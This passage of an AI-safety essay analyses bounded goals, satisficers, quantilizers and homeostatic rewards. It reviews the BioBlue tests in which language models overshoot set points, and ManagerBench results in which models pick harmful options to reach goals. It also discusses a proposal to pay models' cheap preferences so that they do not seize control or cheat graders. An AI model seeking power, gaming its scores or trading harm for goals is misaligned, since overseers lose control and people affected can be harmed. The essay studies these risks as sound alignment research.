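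A set point may seem to conflict with reinforcement learning, which trains a machine to collect as much reward as it can. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the two are compatible if the reward at each step is the reduction in the distance from the set point. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. For any route that ends at the set point, collecting terms gives

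total reward = starting distance − (1 − γ) × total distance along the way

where both totals are discounted by γ. The route with the most reward is therefore the one with the least deviation.

Suppose a room is five degrees too cold and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Heating it fully in one step earns a reward of 5. Heating it to within two degrees of the set point and then finishing in a second step earns 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8. Letting the room cool to seven degrees below the set point and then heating it fully earns −2 + 0.9 × 7 = 4.3. Without discounting, all three would earn 5, and the machine would have no reason to avoid letting the room cool first.

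When results are uncertain, the machine can only minimise its expected distance from the set point, which is how *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) formulates the problem. If the penalty is the square of the distance, the expected penalty is the square of the average error plus the variance, so a machine that hits the set point on average can still lower its expected penalty by making its results less variable.

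### The wish to make sure

The main objection to limited goals is that a machine could still put unlimited effort into making sure it has met them. A machine whose goal is to have 100 paperclips may have miscounted, or somebody may take one. It could count again, buy better cameras or build a wall around the paperclips.

To work this out, suppose the machine's utility is 1 if its owner gets at least 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is its chance of success. If each unit of resources halves the chance of failure, then with r units its expected utility is

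1 − 2^(−r)

| Units of resources | Chance of failure | Expected utility | Gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.969 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 0.999999 | 0.0000005 |

The machine has a point of enough for paperclips but not for resources, because more resources always raise its expected utility. Its preferences over budgets are therefore locally unsaturated again. An objective with a set point has the same problem if extra resources always reduce the variance a little further.

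As with the bounded agent earlier, though, the machine stops if each unit of resources reduces its utility even slightly. If the reduction is 0.001 per unit, the machine maximises 1 − 2^(−r) − 0.001r. The marginal benefit of resources is (ln 2) × 2^(−r), which equals 0.001 when 2^r is about 693. The machine therefore stops at about r = 9.4, with a 1 in 693 chance of failure. If the reduction were a thousand times smaller, it would still stop, at about r = 19.4.

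This result depends on how quickly resources reduce the risk. If the chance of failure were 1/(1 + r), the machine would stop at about 31 units with a penalty of 0.001 per unit, and at 999 with a penalty a thousand times smaller. A penalty limits acquisition much less reliably when the last few risks are hard to remove.

The downside must also be part of the machine's own objective. Using electricity counts against that objective because the electricity could have gone to making paperclips, but harm to a neighbour counts only if the designer included it.

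A designer can add a penalty for excess resources, such as 0.01 times the square of any excess over five units. The machine then stops at about 5.7 units, because the penalty for a very small excess is smaller than the benefit. To hold it at exactly five, the penalty would have to be at least 0.022 per unit of excess from the start.

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, argues for giving machines several homeostatic goals at once. Each goal has a best range, so a machine gains less by pushing any of them to an extreme. In the discussion below the post, Pihlakas considers a machine that hands its task to a sub-agent with a single objective, and rejects the assumption that this has no downside for the main agent, since it remains responsible for whatever the sub-agent does. That is a sensible standard for designers,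 but it restrains the machine only if the machine's objective includes that responsibility.

### Why a satisficer may still seek power

A satisficer doesn't need to raise its chance of success above its threshold. If it requires a 99% chance of getting 100 paperclips, it will accept a plan that offers exactly 99%, but it will also accept one that takes over the factory next door to reach 99.9%.

Turner, whose theorem about rearranging an agent's rewards came up earlier, extended the argument to satisficers. Suppose a machine can reach one outcome by shutting down and two others, X and Y, only by staying on. The outcomes have utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 in some order. The machine chooses at random among the outcomes that meet its threshold of 0.5.

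In four of the six ways to assign the utilities, shutdown is acceptable, and the machine chooses it half the time. In the other two, it always stays on. Averaged over all six, its chance of staying on is two thirds, the same as for a machine that always picks the best outcome. With 99 outcomes that require staying on, the average would be 99% for both machines, whatever the threshold.

The threshold makes no difference because the satisficer chooses based only on the utility of each outcome. If two outcomes swap utilities, they also swap their chances of being chosen. Turner shows that many other rules have this property, including one that picks the worst outcome.

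Choosing outcomes at random is different from acting at random. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who presses buttons at random soon dies. A player who picks a final position at random and then tries to reach it will usually have to survive the first level, because most final positions come after that level.

Thorstad's objection to rearranging rewards applies here too, since training may make some arrangements much more likely than others. The argument also leaves out effort. A machine that considers the easiest plans first and accepts the first one that meets its threshold will probably buy a box of 100 paperclips, but the definition of satisficing doesn't require it to search in that order.

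Turner accepts that the result need not apply to a rule with a built-in bias towards modest behaviour, such as imitating people. A quantilizer has such a bias. It starts from a base distribution, such as how often a competent employee would take each action. It then ranks the actions by utility and picks one at random from the top share, say the best 1%, keeping their relative probabilities from the base distribution.

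This rule makes no action more than 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. If an employee would do something disastrous once in a million decisions, the quantilizer will do it at most once in 10,000. A smaller share gives better results on average but a weaker guarantee. The risk also accumulates with repetition, so over 10,000 independent decisions the chance of at least one disaster could be as high as 63%.

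The quantilizer's safety comes from the base distribution, not from the randomness. If the base distribution gave equal weight to every possible plan, Turner's argument would apply to it as well.

### Tests on language models

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two language models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, would keep to a limit once they had one. They ran ten trials of each task, each lasting 100 steps. At every step the model read the current quantities and its latest reward, then replied with the amounts to consume or harvest.

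In one task, a single quantity had a set point, and random changes pushed it up or down. The reward was lower when the quantity was too high or too low. Both models mostly kept the quantity close to the set point, and they did nothing when it was too high.

Both models did much worse with two independent quantities, A and B, that each had a set point of 100. The right policy was the same as before, applied to each quantity separately. The models sometimes followed it for many steps and then let one quantity go far past its set point. The table describes four of the paper's failed runs.

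| Model and trial | What the model did | How far B was above its set point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, trial 2 | Kept consuming five units of B when B was already too high | 131 at the end |
| GPT-4o mini, trial 4 | Stayed near both set points until step 41, then consumed too much B | 227 at the end |
| GPT-4o mini, trial 6 | Raised its consumption of B to 325 units a step | 10,978 at the end |
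| Claude 3.5 Haiku, trial 10 | Consumed only 0 or 7 units of each quantity | 14 at step 22 |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report runaway behaviour in both models, but all their printed examples of it from this task come from GPT-4o mini. The Claude run they print is clumsy but not extreme.

In a task without set points, more of A or B was always better, but with diminishing returns. A model could harvest at most ten units per step, so the best strategy was to keep the two totals roughly equal. In one run, Claude gave all ten units to A from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of A and 154 of B. A hint in the instructions about the need for balance improved the results. With the hint, Claude finished one run with 659 units of A and 571 of B, but GPT-4o mini finished another with 125 of A and 1,105 of B.

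The remaining task was to harvest a renewable resource that regrew more slowly when less of it was left. Claude harvested too much and GPT-4o mini too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept repeating harvests of two, three and four units after the stock had stopped growing at 20.

The paper gives no failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta's summary of the research, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, explains that averages would hide the pattern, because failures start at different steps and the model may maximise one objective in one run and a different one in the next. These are good reasons not to average the runs, but they don't justify leaving out how many failed. The summary adds that some runs succeeded to the end, and that the model usually did not recover once it went wrong.

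The study ran ten trials per task on two small models from 2024. That is enough to show that such failures can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often they happen, especially in newer models.

### A preference for more, or losing track

The failures so often looked like maximising a single quantity that Pihlakas and Kuriakose deny the models simply became incoherent. They suggest that the models may continue patterns in their own recent replies, or fall back on a habit of maximising that they learned in training. They also suggest that training may have added up rewards in a way that favours extremes, and that long repetition may have changed the models' internal state.

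The printed runs fit the first explanation best. In GPT-4o mini's most extreme run, its consumption of B rose from 15 to 325 in steps of five, with a few interruptions. This looks like continuing a number sequence. An agent that wanted as much B as possible would have had no reason to start so low.

In Claude's run with the two unlimited quantities, A was 14 units behind B at step 4, so giving A a larger share was correct. Claude gave A six units, then seven, eight and nine. A overtook B at step 8, which removed the reason for favouring A, but Claude kept doing so and soon gave it everything.

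GPT-4o mini's small harvests are also evidence against a general preference for more, since it could have taken more without reducing later harvests. However, the pattern explanation is incomplete. In the unbalanced run with the hint, GPT-4o mini began to favour B when B was already ahead, so there was no sensible correction to continue. A later version of *BioBlue* also favours the pattern explanation, but leaves open why the runaway failures occurred only with several objectives.

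Researchers could help settle the matter by removing the record of earlier steps, which the models did not need for these tasks, and showing them only the current quantities. If the overconsumption stopped, the record was probably causing it. If it continued, a preference for more would become more plausible. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (2025) is a follow-up plan for finding out when, why and how models collapse into maximising one thing.

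Models also lose track of goals that have no upper limit. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a test in which language models run a simulated vending machine business. Every model failed in some runs, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. As in *BioBlue*, the failures did not seem to come from the context window filling up. This suggests that some of the failures come from long tasks in general, not from having to recognise when there is enough.

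Other failures don't come from losing track. *ManagerBench* (2025) gave models choices between achieving an operational goal and avoiding harm. The models rated the harmfulness of the options much as people did, but many still chose the harmful option to achieve the goal. A model can therefore understand and remember a limit but still give it too little weight, which would be a problem even if its goal were modest.

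If the explanation based on training rewards is right, a practical remedy would be to train models with concave rewards, in which each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. Suppose a model divides ten units between A and B. If its reward is A + B, every division is equally good, and if A counts even slightly more than B, the best division gives everything to A. If the reward is ln A + ln B, the best division is five units each. In December 2025, Pihlakas and Kuriakose's research group, Three Laws, published an agenda for training models with concave rewards like this.

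Such rewards could prevent a model from neglecting B, but they would not make it stop seeking more. The logarithm always increases, so ln A + ln B is strictly monotone for positive quantities. A point of enough requires a target or a set point as well, and the tests suggest that a model may follow one for 40 steps and then stop following it.

### Satisfying preferences that cost little

Developers may also build a machine whose point of enough they did not choose. Training might, for example, leave it wanting high scores from whoever grades its work. In 2026 an AI safety researcher proposed that developers satisfy such unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources.

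This proposal is modeled on hunger, which can drive people to steal. A well-fed person can be trusted today, even if they will be hungry again tomorrow. A machine whose goal is high scores has a reason to cheat only if cheating is the best way to get them. Developers could give it a high score after every task unless they caught it undermining their control, and perhaps add a small bonus for good work.

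Suppose the machine values the guaranteed score at 0.99 and the most it could get by seizing control at 1. If it tries to seize control and fails, it gets nothing. It will cooperate as long as its chance of success is below 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their promise. If it is 90% confident in them, it will rebel only if its chance of success is above about 89%. At 50% confidence, that threshold falls to about 50%.

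This is a partial answer to the making-sure objection. The machine might like to be more certain of its scores, but trying to seize control of them puts the scores it already has at risk. The answer works only while the attempt is risky. The proposal's author accepts that meeting a machine's easily satisfied preferences will not keep it safe once it is vastly more powerful than people.

The proposal has three main conditions: the machine must not appear to undermine control, the payments must not make its work much worse, and they must not make it substantially more likely to pursue ambitious goals of its own. The last condition is the hardest to check. If nine tenths of a machine's motivation is a desire for scores and one tenth is a desire for power, satisfying the desire for scores may leave the desire for power to determine what it does. The machine might be more cautious because it could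 still lose scores if the developers caught it, but it would otherwise behave much like a machine that wanted only power.

A satisfied machine might also stop trying hard. Developers could train it to work harder, but the training might make it care less about the payments or want larger ones. But a machine that no longer needs to chase scores may do more honest work on tasks that people find hard to check. According to the proposal, this could be the main benefit of the approach for early systems that help with safety research.

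Developers first have to find out what the model wants. They could offer it a choice between a fixed payment and a gamble on whatever cheap thing it wants most, then adjust the payment until the model no longer prefers the gamble. In two trials of a version of this method, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's 2026 model, denied having such preferences, though in one it chose a $50 donation to charity. The denials could be honest, or the model may have inferred from the description of the experiment that developers would disapprove of hidden wants.

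Some preferences are also hard to test in this way. Developers can repeat an experiment about the score on a single task, but if a machine has a preference for being stored permanently, they will either store a permanent copy of it or not.

Bostrom distinguishes between resource-satiable values, which a limited quantity of resources can satisfy fully or almost fully, and insatiable values, for which further resources always matter a great deal. Suppose two agents share a million units of resources. One has the utility function 1 − 2^(−r), where r is the number of units it receives, and the other values every unit equally. Giving the first agent 20 units satisfies it almost completely and leaves 99.998% of the total for the second.

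The first agent would still prefer a 21st unit, but it has almost nothing to gain by competing for more. If both agents valued every unit equally, any unit one gained would be an equal loss to the other, however many units there were.
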